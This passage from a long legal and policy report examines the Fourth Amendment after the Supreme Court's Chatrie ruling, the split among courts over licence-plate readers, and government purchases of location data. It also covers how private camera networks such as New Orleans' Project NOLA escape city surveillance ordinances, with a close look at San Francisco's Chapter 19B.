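- Two hours can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. In this case, the records of three of the nine users showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.
- The Fourth Amendment has never applied only to large intrusions. An officer who opens a front door and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house.
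- Police could pick the two hours they wanted from a nearly complete record, so the short period did little to limit their power.

Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote for different reasons. He would abandon the *Katz* test and ask whether the government had searched the person's own "papers" or "effects", as the Fourth Amendment puts it. Chatrie could edit, export or delete his Location History, Google described it in its terms as the user's information, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Gorsuch therefore considered the record Chatrie's own, and thought he still owned it after storing it with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet. This reasoning would protect a customer's account but probably not a passer-by, who cannot edit or delete a neighbour's recording and does not obviously own it.

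Alito, who had objected to long-term tracking in *Jones*, dissented. He argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to Google just as Miller gave his cheques to a bank, and that two hours of location data around a public place was nothing like the record in *Carpenter*. He warned that the majority had set no clear limit on its ruling. Bank cards are nearly as indispensable as phones and also reveal which clinics and churches people pay, yet police can still get bank records without a warrant. He also thought the Court should not have taken the case, since the officers had relied on a warrant in good faith and the ruling was very unlikely to help Chatrie. Google had already moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants.

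Justice Clarence Thomas joined the part of Alito's dissent about whether to hear the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of the rest and added a paragraph of her own. She accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie could not expect privacy in voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant itself was valid and returned that question to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third stages were invalid because the police, rather than a judge, chose whose records to open. Police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the request only because Google insisted.

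### Data that the police did not demand

Google handed over Chatrie's records because a warrant ordered it to, so the Court had no reason to consider companies that volunteer or sell records to the police. The wording of its opinion supports more than one answer. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which would not cover volunteered data. Elsewhere she described the search as accessing or acquiring the data, which would also cover data that a company gives or sells to the police. She also rejected the idea that information people entrust to a company "can be freely passed on to the government".

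A customer whose phone company volunteered his location history could rely on that last phrase. The police would cite the private search rule, but it might not cover records that nobody at the company had examined.

People who confide in chatbots may have gained the most. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, an analysis by WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case for neither side, suggests that this comparison lays the groundwork for protecting many other types of stored personal data. A long conversation with a chatbot looks much like such a document. However, the Court did not change the rule that police can search without a warrant in a genuine emergency, and OpenAI's referrals to the police are meant for emergencies.

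A passer-by has no account with the camera's owner and no document that belongs to him, so he must rely on the other part of the ruling, which concerns what a large collection of sightings reveals.

### Plate readers divide the courts

Number-plate databases are the first real test of that half. A month after the Chatrie ruling, The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reported that some legal scholars and opponents of plate readers expected the ruling to affect these databases. Flock disagreed. Goldsticker (2026), the company's vice-president for litigation, argued in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* that Google's data was continuous and comprehensive, whereas a plate reader makes separate observations of vehicles on public roads.

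A court can cite Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* for or against Flock. In Flock's favor, she distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had revealed only a journey on public roads, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. But *Jones* involved a car, and Kagan repeated with approval the view of five justices that tracking it was a search even though it moved in public.

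The best-known lawsuit began before *Chatrie*, when Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, two drivers represented by the Institute for Justice, sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras. They said in a court filing, quoted by Courthouse News, that the city had 176 cameras and that anyone with access could mine the data for "people's movements, habits, and routines". WHRO (2026), the local public broadcaster, reported that the cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months, and Arrington's 325 times.

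In 2025 a federal judge allowed the drivers' suit over Norfolk's camera system to proceed, saying that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy (quoted in Institute for Justice, 2025). After seeing the evidence, the court ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Favorable Ruling for City of Norfolk in Fourth Amendment Challenge* (2026), an announcement by the city's lawyers, emphasises that the decision resolved every claim against Norfolk. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), which supports the drivers, says the court ruled for the city mainly because it found that the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements.

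The judge called a definitive answer "elusive" and concluded that in Norfolk, at least, the answer was "not today". The outcome might differ in a city with more cameras, or in Norfolk itself in a few years.

The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had decided the Baltimore case. Their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* in April, two months before *Chatrie*, and the court apparently had not ruled by late November. The drivers' expert witness, Wheeler (2026), regularly works with police departments but agrees with the drivers about the remedy. In *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*, he acknowledged that his view might put off some of his clients.

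Trial courts have disagreed since *Chatrie*. In September a federal judge in California, Virginia Phillips, ruled in *United States v. Riley* that police investigating two kidnappings did not conduct a search when they queried two cities' Flock cameras and obtained four photographs from each showing where the suspect had been. Phillips found that officers could not have reconstructed his complete routes from the photographs, even with information from other sources. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) that this was the first such ruling he knew of since *Chatrie* and that he expected an appeal.

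On 1 October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite conclusion in the case of Melisa Kyle. A plate reader on a Tulsa County deputy's patrol car had read her California number plate. The deputy searched for it in Flock and entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although the plate was all he knew about the car, according to the ruling quoted in Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). The database returned a month of records showing more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill barred prosecutors from using the evidence deputies later found in the car. She wrote that we might expect a friend to mention seeing us drive past a shop last week, but not to present a log of everywhere our car had been for 30 days.

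Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*, according to Smalley (2026) in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*. Her decision does not bind other judges, and in November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, found it unpersuasive. He wrote that the database gives only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" (quoted in Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Hill had worried about what networks could become if they kept growing, but Lewis replied that a court must rule on the facts as they are. An Ohio court also decided that police need no warrant, according to Frank (2026) in *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*.

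The number of sightings does not explain why these courts disagreed:

| Case | Source of the records | Records of one person or car | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone networks | About 101 a day | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | About 720 a day | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | 176 plate readers in one city | 475 in four and a half months, or about 3.5 a day | No |
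| *Riley* (September 2026) | Plate readers in two cities | Eight photographs in all | No |
| *Kyle* (October 2026) | Plate readers in several states | More than 50 in a month, or roughly two a day | Yes |

Kyle won and Schmidt lost, even though her car appeared in the records less often per day than his. Geography may partly explain the different outcomes, because sightings in several states show long journeys that a single city's cameras would miss. *Chatrie* also came between the two decisions.

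A daily count of sightings is a poor measure of what plate readers reveal. If 5% of blocks have a reader, a driver who makes two 40-block trips a day can expect about four sightings, close to Schmidt's figure. If every block had one, there would be 80 sightings a day, still fewer than the 101 in *Carpenter*, but they would show the driver's entire route. A phone produces a higher count partly because it keeps reporting its position while its owner sits at a desk.

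The judges mainly disagree about whether to look at what the officer obtained or at what the database could show. Phillips looked at the eight photographs. Kagan's answer on the two hours of data favours the database approach, because she held that whether something is a search does not depend on what it turns up. WilmerHale also reads the opinion as making the type of information matter more than the size of the request. But Kagan was describing a record of nearly everywhere a phone had been, so a judge who thinks a plate-reader network has too many gaps to be comparable can accept her reasoning and still rule for the police.

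Under a rule based on coverage, the same police query might become a search once a dozen residents' associations put readers at their gates and share them, even though no official decided to expand surveillance. Judges would also need to know how many sensors a system can reach, which the Monroe County sheriff has not disclosed. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026), in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*, advise plate-reader companies that the features of their systems may drive future rulings. A vendor could respond by storing sightings for less time or by limiting searches across state lines.

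Appeals courts will probably have to settle the matter. The Sixth Circuit is considering *United States v. Sturdivant*, in which EFF and the ACLU filed a brief in November asking the court to require a warrant for automated license plate reader (ALPR) searches (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*). The Eleventh Circuit heard a similar case in July and had not decided it by mid-September.

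Commentators disagree about where the law is heading. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) judged that such challenges are still unlikely to succeed. *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees plate readers as heading for a conflict with the Constitution. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argued on 10 November that recent federal and state cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. The Alabama ruling two weeks later makes that trend look weaker than his title suggests.

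Requiring a warrant would affect some searches much more than others. Detectives looking for a kidnapper's car could normally explain to a judge why they wanted records of its movements, or rely on the emergency exception. The deputy in Tulsa could not have done either, because an out-of-state plate is not evidence of a crime. Searches for every vehicle that passed a place at a certain time would raise the question the Supreme Court left unresolved in *Chatrie*, which is whether a judge can approve a search that begins with everyone nearby.

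### Video that software can search

No court in these cases had to rule on a network of contributed video cameras. The closest rulings concern fixed cameras that police installed themselves. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit held that agents did not conduct a search when they watched the outside of a man's house for about 18 months with three cameras on poles. In 2022, the judges of the First Circuit split evenly over whether eight months of similar recording was a search. Those decisions came before *Chatrie*, but they suggest that a person would have difficulty challenging police in court for obtaining a neighbour's doorbell video of his front door, even if it covered months.

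Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, argues in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025) that AI changes the constitutional question about cameras because software can find and follow people through recorded video in ways an officer watching a screen cannot. If he is right, Roberts's sentence about "conventional" security cameras should give the police less protection than it appears to. Re-identification joins recordings from many cameras, each covering one place, into an account of where one person went.

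The strength of this argument depends on what an officer asks the system to do. If police ask for a shop's video of the ten minutes around a robbery, the public exposure rule should defeat almost any objection. If they ask for every appearance of a woman in a red coat across the city over the past month, the result resembles the log that troubled Hill, and it also includes trips on foot, which a plate reader misses. The Baltimore ruling supports the woman's objection, because the court treated an anonymous dot as a trackable person once police could connect it to other records.

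The police would have two good replies. First, contributed cameras cluster in shopping streets, so a month of video may show a person only for a few hours downtown. Second, re-identification makes mistakes, and a timeline that might belong to any of three women does not reveal anyone's whole life. The second reply is awkward, though, because the department would have to tell the court that its evidence is unreliable.

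Flock's argument about public roads is weaker for some contributed cameras than for its own. The indoor entrance cameras in Detroit's Project Green Light flats record when tenants come and go and who visits them, which is closer to what worried Kagan than a recording of a car passing a roadside camera. Many courts have found little privacy in shared hallways, so a tenant would still need to persuade a judge that months of searchable recordings differ from a neighbour's glimpse.

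A passer-by would also start with fewer votes at the Supreme Court than Chatrie did, because Gorsuch's reasoning depends on property that the passer-by does not have. Unless one of the dissenters changed sides, all five justices who joined Kagan's opinion would have to agree to extend it to the passer-by.

### Buying the data

The government can also buy records. Kagan noted that weather, fast-food and fitness apps collect their users' locations. Data brokers buy such records and resell them. An agency may therefore be able to buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand from Google. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data for intelligence purposes.

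The agencies' best precedent for buying data without a warrant is *Maryland v. Macon* (1985). A plain-clothes detective walked into an adult bookshop, looked at the goods on display and bought two magazines, which prosecutors used as evidence. The Supreme Court held that he had neither searched nor seized anything, because the shop had invited the public in and willingly sold him the magazines.

Sobel concludes in *End-Running Warrants* that the Constitution does not apply to these purchases. He points to the requirement of state action, since a broker that gathers data for its own business and sells it willingly is hard to describe as an agent of the police. On this view, protection has to come from legislators, and Congress has considered bills to ban such purchases.

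In an earlier article, *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024), Tokson, the law professor who sees a trend against plate readers, argued instead that buying the kind of sensitive information *Carpenter* protects should count as a search. There is good reason to treat the magazines differently, because the bookshop sold its own goods and the detective learned nothing about anyone else's private life, whereas a broker sells a record of someone who is not part of the transaction. Similarly, police could not get around a tenant's rights by paying the landlord to let them search the flat.

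The comparison with the landlord works only if the tracked person keeps some privacy in the broker's copy. *Chatrie* makes that easier to argue. Kagan gave little weight to users' having switched on Location History because the prompt told them so little. Many people who let a weather app use their location presumably know even less about where the data ends up. Users would have a weaker claim if the app clearly explained that it sold location data to the government. Under Gorsuch's approach, the claim would depend on whether the app's terms and state law gave the user any property in the record.

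Agencies can also point out that the data is for sale. The Court has limited some of its rulings on new technology to tools that the general public does not use, and if any company can buy a month of a person's movements, it is harder to argue that society expects them to stay private. But brokers mostly sell in bulk to businesses. An ordinary person cannot easily look up where a neighbour went last Tuesday, so a commercial market does not expose someone's movements the way walking down a street does.

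The Supreme Court has not decided whether buying data is a search. Those who think it is can find their most helpful sentence in Alito's dissent. He complained that the majority's rule makes police get a warrant whenever they "access any cell-phone location information" that a company holds, and buying records is a way of accessing them. But dissenting judges tend to describe the majority's ruling in broad terms, and lower courts do not have to follow his description.

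The plate-reader cases decided since June offer some indirect evidence. Police departments usually reach Flock's database through a paid subscription, and Hill still treated a query as a search. Lewis disagreed with her about how much the database revealed, but did not argue that police may search any data they pay to access. These cases are an imperfect guide to data brokers because many of the cameras in Flock's network already collect data for the police.

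A company such as Orchestra, the San Francisco start-up that sells searchable entries from cameras on business premises, would raise all these difficulties at once if a police department became a customer. The shops agreed to host the cameras, the company recorded the street for its own profit, and the department would be buying a service that other customers can also buy. A passer-by's best argument would be about the officer's query. If the query returned a timeline of someone's movements over a month, a judge who agreed with Hill could rule that it was a search, regardless of who owned the cameras or what the police had paid.

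## How private ownership escapes city oversight

A city can limit its own police's use of volunteered footage even where the Constitution does not. Some American cities have passed surveillance ordinances, which require public approval before a department acquires or uses monitoring technology. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, adopted a well-known one in 2019. The ordinance's findings state that enforceable safeguards must be in place before any department deploys such technology.

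These laws take effect when officials seek money, acquire equipment or sign an agreement. Donors can pay for a private network's cameras, shops can host them, and officers can receive the results on their phones without the city doing any of those things. Biometric Update pointed out that the network may already cover the streets by the time police want a formal arrangement. Police can also avoid review without a private network. Aronczyk (2026), in *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*, reported that New York's police had adopted their systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

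### San Francisco's Chapter 19B

San Francisco's ordinance, Chapter 19B of its Administrative Code, covers software and devices designed mainly to collect or process information that someone could link to a person or group. Before using such technology, a department must publish a report on its likely effects and then get the Board of Supervisors to approve a written policy for using it and handling the data. The Board should approve the policy only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the policy protects civil liberties.

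In the text that the San Francisco Board of Supervisors enacted, five acts require an approved policy:

- seeking or accepting money or donations for surveillance technology, including gifts of equipment
- acquiring or borrowing the technology, even for free
- using it for a purpose, in a manner or in a place that no approved policy covers
- agreeing with an outside body to acquire, share or use it
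- making an "oral or written agreement" under which an outside body regularly supplies information from its own surveillance technology

The fifth trigger is the most likely to cover a private network, because it applies even if the city buys and borrows nothing. But a later clause protects a department's right to receive and use "information gathered by a non-City entity or individual". The only limits on that right are the chapter's ban on face recognition and any restrictions in a policy approved under the fifth trigger.

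It makes more sense to read the chapter as requiring Board approval for a standing agreement while leaving people free to hand over evidence in the ordinary way. A lawyer for the police could argue that if the Board has approved no policy, there are no restrictions and officers may accept whatever outsiders send, but that reading would leave the fifth trigger with almost no effect.

On this reading, a detective can ask a shop for its recording of a robbery without approval, because one clip is not a regular supply. If the shop sends clips every week on the understanding that it will continue, the arrangement begins to look like an oral agreement. The trigger for approval does not specify how many clips amount to an agreement, and a critic would have to learn of the understanding before challenging it.

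A standing live feed needs an approved policy. In September 2022 the Board voted 7 to 4 for a 15-month trial policy on cameras the city did not own. With the owner's permission, police could watch live for up to 24 hours during life-threatening emergencies, at large events that raised safety concerns, and in criminal investigations, including some into misdemeanours. Under this policy, police did not need a separate vote for each shop, because the chapter requires no new approval for uses that an existing policy covers.

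In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened the law by passing Proposition E. Police may now start using a surveillance technology and submit a policy for it within a year. They may keep using it unless the Board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy. Previously, police could not use a new technology until the Board approved it.

Proposition E mentions acquiring and using technology but not agreements to receive someone else's data. Opponents could therefore argue that the Board still has to approve a partnership with a company such as Orchestra in advance. Police would probably answer that searching the company's system counts as using technology.

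The proposition also exempted "public safety cameras" from Chapter 19B. Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*, the police chief can approve these after a community meeting. The exemption probably does not cover contributed cameras, because the definition quoted in the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) includes only cameras that the city installs.

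The awkwardly worded face recognition ban forbids departments to obtain or use the technology, or information from it, "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". An officer who received a private network's face match on a personal phone might therefore claim to be outside the ban. The chapter also excuses a department that unintentionally receives a match, but only if the department did not request it and logs the event in its surveillance report.

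### Project NOLA

Both questions have come up in New Orleans. Bryan Lagarde, a former city police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), Project NOLA has access to about 5,000 cameras across the city, more than 200 of which can match faces. Businesses and residents host its cameras or connect their own, and the video goes to a control room in rented offices at the University of New Orleans. Stanley's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026) adds that members of Lagarde's family make up most of the board and that the police department let Project NOLA put cameras on city property.

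New Orleans does not fund Project NOLA, which took in $806,724 in 2023 from donors, camera hosts and other local governments. Those governments, from Florida to Colorado, pay it to help monitor cameras in their own towns. Project NOLA bought its first batch of face-matching cameras, which can detect a person from about 700 feet away, with part of an $87,000 bequest from a local woman. The city council therefore had no contract or budget item to vote on when face matching began in early 2023.

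Lagarde compiled a database of names and faces, partly from police mug shots. In 2023 Project NOLA said the database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". The watchlists that trigger alerts are much shorter, and had about 250 people on them when NPR published *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Some officers had installed the app on their phones that showed these alerts.

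Lagarde told the Post that police could not search the system for a person or change the watchlist themselves. They still influenced who was on it, because Project NOLA took names from press releases and social media alerts by the police and other agencies, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). Lagarde told Schirm (2025), a reporter for the television station WDSU, that the system scanned only for people with felony warrants, but five months later he told NPR that he also tracked people on his own initiative if they appeared to be involved in serious crime.

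Schirm also tested how closely the network can follow someone. Lagarde added himself to the watchlist and walked around the French Quarter, the city's main nightlife district, for 90 minutes. The cameras flagged him 74 times, about once every 73 seconds.

Project NOLA appears to keep video for about 30 days, the figure Lagarde gave to both the Post and Schirm in 2025. Fox News reported 10 days for most feeds unless they captured a crime. But Lagarde told the Post that he could pull up every clip of a person from the previous 30 days, which he could not do if the system deleted most video after 10. No outsider has confirmed the limit, and it does not apply to copies. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who investigated the network, found videos of suspects in online folders that anyone could open.

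### What the 2022 ordinance allowed

Unlike San Francisco's triggers, the main New Orleans rules restrict how police use face recognition, whoever owns the cameras. The council banned the technology in December 2020, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, it let police use face recognition to investigate certain crimes. In August it voted 6 to 0 to add safeguards. An early draft required a judge to approve each request, but the council dropped this after judges said they did not know enough about the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

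Under these rules, police could seek a face match only for a specific suspect in a violent crime. They had to send a still image to a state-run centre, which could report a match only if two trained examiners agreed. Police also had to tell the council every quarter how many requests they had made. The ordinance barred police from using face recognition as a general "surveillance tool".

Investigators complained that the official process was slow. According to records police gave the council, that process had helped with only one case leading to an arrest since October 2022. Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that it had played a part in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The Post found that at least four of the people arrested with the network's help faced only non-violent charges. None of the arrests The Post identified appeared in the police department's reports to the council.

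Schirm later reported at least 43 arrests in 2025. The city did not count the arrests and Project NOLA publicises only some of its matches, so nobody can check these totals or tell how many people the system wrongly identified.

Jason Williams, the district attorney, defended the police, telling the Post that a call from Lagarde was no different from a call from a resident who saw a crime through her window. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, also defended them, telling Schirm that the ordinance let police use face recognition if they had neither requested it nor controlled the system. If he is right, the New Orleans exception resembles San Francisco's exception for unintentional receipt and might cover an alert that no one requested.

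It would not cover cases in which police went to Lagarde for help. In 2024, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent him stills from the city's own cameras. Lagarde used clothing recognition to find earlier video with a clearer view of the suspect's face, then face recognition to suggest a name. The detective found pictures of the man on social media, saw that his appearance and tattoos matched, and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist. A few days later the cameras recognised him in the French Quarter, and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

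The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify the man but did not mention face recognition or the alert. Sergeant David Barnes told the Post that the detective had asked only for video of the suspect, not for his location. Even so, the department received a face match and used it as a lead without going through the state centre.

Omissions like this also affect defendants, who cannot challenge a match they do not know about. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, complained that Project NOLA, as a private organization, had no duty to share match information that could be critical evidence in court.

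### The pause and the emails

The Post began requesting public records about the alerts in February 2025. In early April, after a captain raised concerns during a review, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, the head of the police department, told Project NOLA to turn the alerts off until she was sure they were legal. The order first covered the district that includes the French Quarter and was extended to the whole city a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

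Her order stopped the automatic messages to city officers' phones, but the cameras kept matching faces. Project NOLA's staff continued to receive the alerts and passed on the locations of wanted people by phone, text and email. Lagarde said state police and several federal agencies also still received automatic alerts (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*).

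Two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance to make the practice legal. It would have allowed live face matching in investigations of 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Police would have needed a supervisor's approval for each use and could not have made an arrest on a face match alone. Outside networks would have had to sign a contract with the city and follow its reporting rules, or lose their role.

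The council never voted down the proposal, although Stanley describes the outcome as its refusal to endorse Project NOLA. The council postponed the discussion several times, and Thomas then withdrew the ordinance, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

That September Project NOLA itself cut off the police department's remote access to all its cameras. It objected to a policy by the mayor, LaToya Cantrell, that let police release footage to television producers without the camera owners' consent. Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy* explained that officers then had to visit a monitoring centre or request clips. Lagarde said he would restore access only when the council banned such releases or Cantrell left office. The city had come to rely on the system but had no contract with its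 owner, who could set conditions for the police.

Kirkpatrick met Lagarde on 4 November, and Project NOLA restored remote viewing but not the face alerts, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. The next day Lagarde told a detective by email that he expected to be able to "switch PN back on" for the department soon and had reactivated her account. Stanley found the message unclear. The account was probably for ordinary remote viewing, so the email is weak evidence that officers had resumed using face recognition.

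Other emails are stronger evidence. Wollenweber obtained thousands of pages from the police through public records requests. According to Stanley, they confirm that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that he could find suspects with face recognition. Officers also asked him to trace what suspects already in custody had done earlier. One officer wanted video of a man wearing a particular bag before a robbery.

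Wollenweber filed complaints against officers who had sent photographs. The department dismissed the complaints, saying that the requests did not count as a "use" of face recognition. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ordinance. At the time, the police said they had no face recognition software of their own and sent requests to the state centre. The council's quarterly reports were to count those requests, so the council meant to regulate asking an outside body for a match.

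The department's draft rules also contradict its position. The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, an undated draft chapter of its operations manual, would require officers to log every request for face recognition, including requests to "any outside entity". Only trained investigators and outside bodies with a written agreement would have access.

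The dispute over "use" may also help explain why the police have so few records. In the opinion article *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras*, Wollenweber (2025) wrote that the department claimed to have no records of using face recognition. If the department does not count a request to Lagarde as use, it has no reason to record it as use.

As far as published accounts show, the council had still not authorised the arrangement by late 2026. Stanley presumed in April that officers were still requesting face matches, but acknowledged he had no proof. Wollenweber had received no police records from after November. The cameras kept operating, and Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described people in the city as under face recognition surveillance in the summer of 2026.

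The council treats police-run equipment differently. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

### Who should control the cameras

Lagarde argues that Project NOLA is more accountable than a government system would be because every host can unplug a camera, so the network depends on people's trust. He told NPR that he requires a case number for each face recognition request from law enforcement and planned a website showing how many requests he receives and from which agencies. He also says the police have too few officers to watch the streets. In May 2025, after ten men escaped from the city jail, the cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter, and police caught both, according to Schirm.

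Hosts can unplug their cameras, but that does little for the people the cameras record. A bar owner who is pleased with the service has little reason to object when the system misidentifies a passer-by, and will probably never hear about it. Hosts also cannot inspect the watchlist. Wollenweber told Stanley that Project NOLA's staff had looked up associates of apparent gang members on social media and added the associates' pictures to the watchlist.

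Kirkpatrick values the technology but wants the city to run it. She asked the council to restore the alerts, saying, "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert", as quoted in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. But she told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Under a city system, she said, the law could ban police from identifying people at protests.

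The ACLU objects to both models. Stanley argues that officers used a private body to avoid public accountability, and that live face matching would give the government enormous power over ordinary people even if it followed the rules. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana warned that state or federal officials could take over a city-run system for purposes such as immigration enforcement. Without a clearer ban, she told NPR, "I think we've defaulted to a private model."

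Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, Agaro (2025) argued in *Project Dystopia* that the council should bring back the 2020 ban rather than give wider powers to police who had ignored modest limits. Supporters of a city system could reply that the ban would stop city officers from using the matches but leave Lagarde's cameras running for everyone else, including the state police.

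### The open-records gap

The public has different rights to see video from a city-run camera system and from Project NOLA, even if both record the same street and keep the video for the same length of time. The City of New Orleans' *Pioneering Citywide Safety through Real-Time Monitoring* explains that the city keeps unarchived footage for 30 days. Someone in a road accident can file a public records request for video that police saved, or subpoena other footage.

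Because Project NOLA is a private organisation, public records law does not cover its footage in the same way. Schirm reported that supporters believe this gives crime victims and camera hosts more privacy, since journalists and strangers cannot request the video. This is a reasonable argument for withholding footage of a victim, but it does not justify withholding the number of face searches, the watchlist rules or the error rate, which can be disclosed without identifying anyone.

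Wollenweber got around part of the gap by asking the police for their emails with Lagarde, which public records law covers even if it does not cover Project NOLA's own copies. This works only if officers use official accounts and the department responds. The emails would not reveal phone calls, or matches that Project NOLA never sent to the police.

### Police foundations

Private money can also pay for technology that the police use. A police foundation is a charity that raises private funds for a police department. The Atlanta Police Foundation negotiated a multimillion-dollar purchase of the Fusus platform for the city's police. Biometric Update reported that a city ethics investigation later examined a police official who had worked for the foundation. The official had consulted for Fusus and held an interest in the company while working for the police department.

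The ethics office found that the official had violated disclosure rules and created an appearance of impropriety. The official appealed. The findings did not establish that the purchase was illegal, but they show why it matters who negotiates such a deal. When a city buys directly from a vendor, residents can look for conflicts of interest in the city's contract records, but here a private charity acted as an intermediary between the company and the department.

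San Francisco's ordinance would cover a gift like Atlanta's, because it applies to technology acquired without payment, including donated equipment. But under Proposition E, the police could use the gift for a year before submitting a policy. If a foundation kept the system and let officers log in, the ordinance should still apply, because it also covers agreements to share technology.

New Orleans also has such a foundation, the New Orleans Police and Justice Foundation (NOPJF). On its *SafeCam NOLA* page, it invites residents to join the police camera registry and describes a second programme, SafeCam Platinum, through which they can link cameras. The foundation's head, Melanie Talia, told Schirm that pausing Project NOLA's alerts put public safety at risk. A foundation that raises money for the police can therefore also recruit contributors and campaign for the technology, while residents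 have no vote on who leads the foundation.

### Do surveillance ordinances change police practice?

San Francisco's experience suggests that a city can approve many policies under a surveillance ordinance and still leave some police technology without one. The Controller's Office, which audits city departments, found that by August 2024 the city had approved policies for 53 uses of surveillance technology, including the police department's plate readers and gunshot detectors. But 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. Departments were supposed to propose policies for these by the end of 2019, but the law let them keep using the technology while they waited for the Board of Supervisors to decide.

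Lack of staff was one reason for the delay. San Francisco assigned one full-time employee to administer the ordinance and gave the responsible committee no extra money. Nearby San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team. San Jose also reviews low-risk technology less closely, whereas San Francisco's ordinance required the same approval process for a device that counts park visitors as for a powerful drone.

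Nobody in San Francisco had the job of checking whether departments obeyed the ordinance. Departments reported their own emergency uses and their own responses to complaints. Of six emergency reports that police had posted, two were late, one by 45 days. The city keeps no central record of emergency uses, so other departments may have had some that they never reported.

The reports that departments did submit often contained little information. Auditors who reviewed 12 technologies found that all the annual reports had arrived on time, but some did not explain what the technology had achieved. In its report on drones, the fire department said only that it had used them according to policy. San Francisco's police reported how many alerts their gunshot detectors had produced, but not how many were correct. San Jose, by contrast, reported that 64% of its alerts in 2023 were real gunshots and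 19% were false alarms.

California law limits a city's power over county offices, so the district attorney and the sheriff can claim an exemption from most of these duties by certifying that the rules would obstruct their work. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's department. The operator of a private network could therefore avoid a vote by approaching the sheriff instead of the police.

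The Controller's Office recommended matching the level of oversight to the risk. The Board rejected the recommendation, saying the responsible committee already did this in practice. The city administrator accepted the other five recommendations, including a plan to consider more staff. An amendment in December 2024 made reporting less frequent by replacing each technology's annual report with one combined report per department every two years.

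The audit mostly measured paperwork, and the auditors chose their samples for convenience. It cannot show whether the ordinance led officers to watch fewer people or make better decisions. It does establish that the public in San Francisco often lacked the information needed to judge these effects.

A ban can also fail when it applies to a city's own police but not to others who can run searches for them. The Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, got around bans on face recognition by quietly asking police in neighbouring towns to run searches. New Orleans officers did much the same with a non-profit.

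Outside enforcement can put some pressure on a department. San Francisco's ordinance lets people affected by a violation sue if the city does not correct it within 30 days of a written complaint. Secure Justice, a campaign group, complained about the missing police policies in June 2023 and took legal action in July 2024. More than a year later, the auditors still listed 22 police technologies that had no policy.

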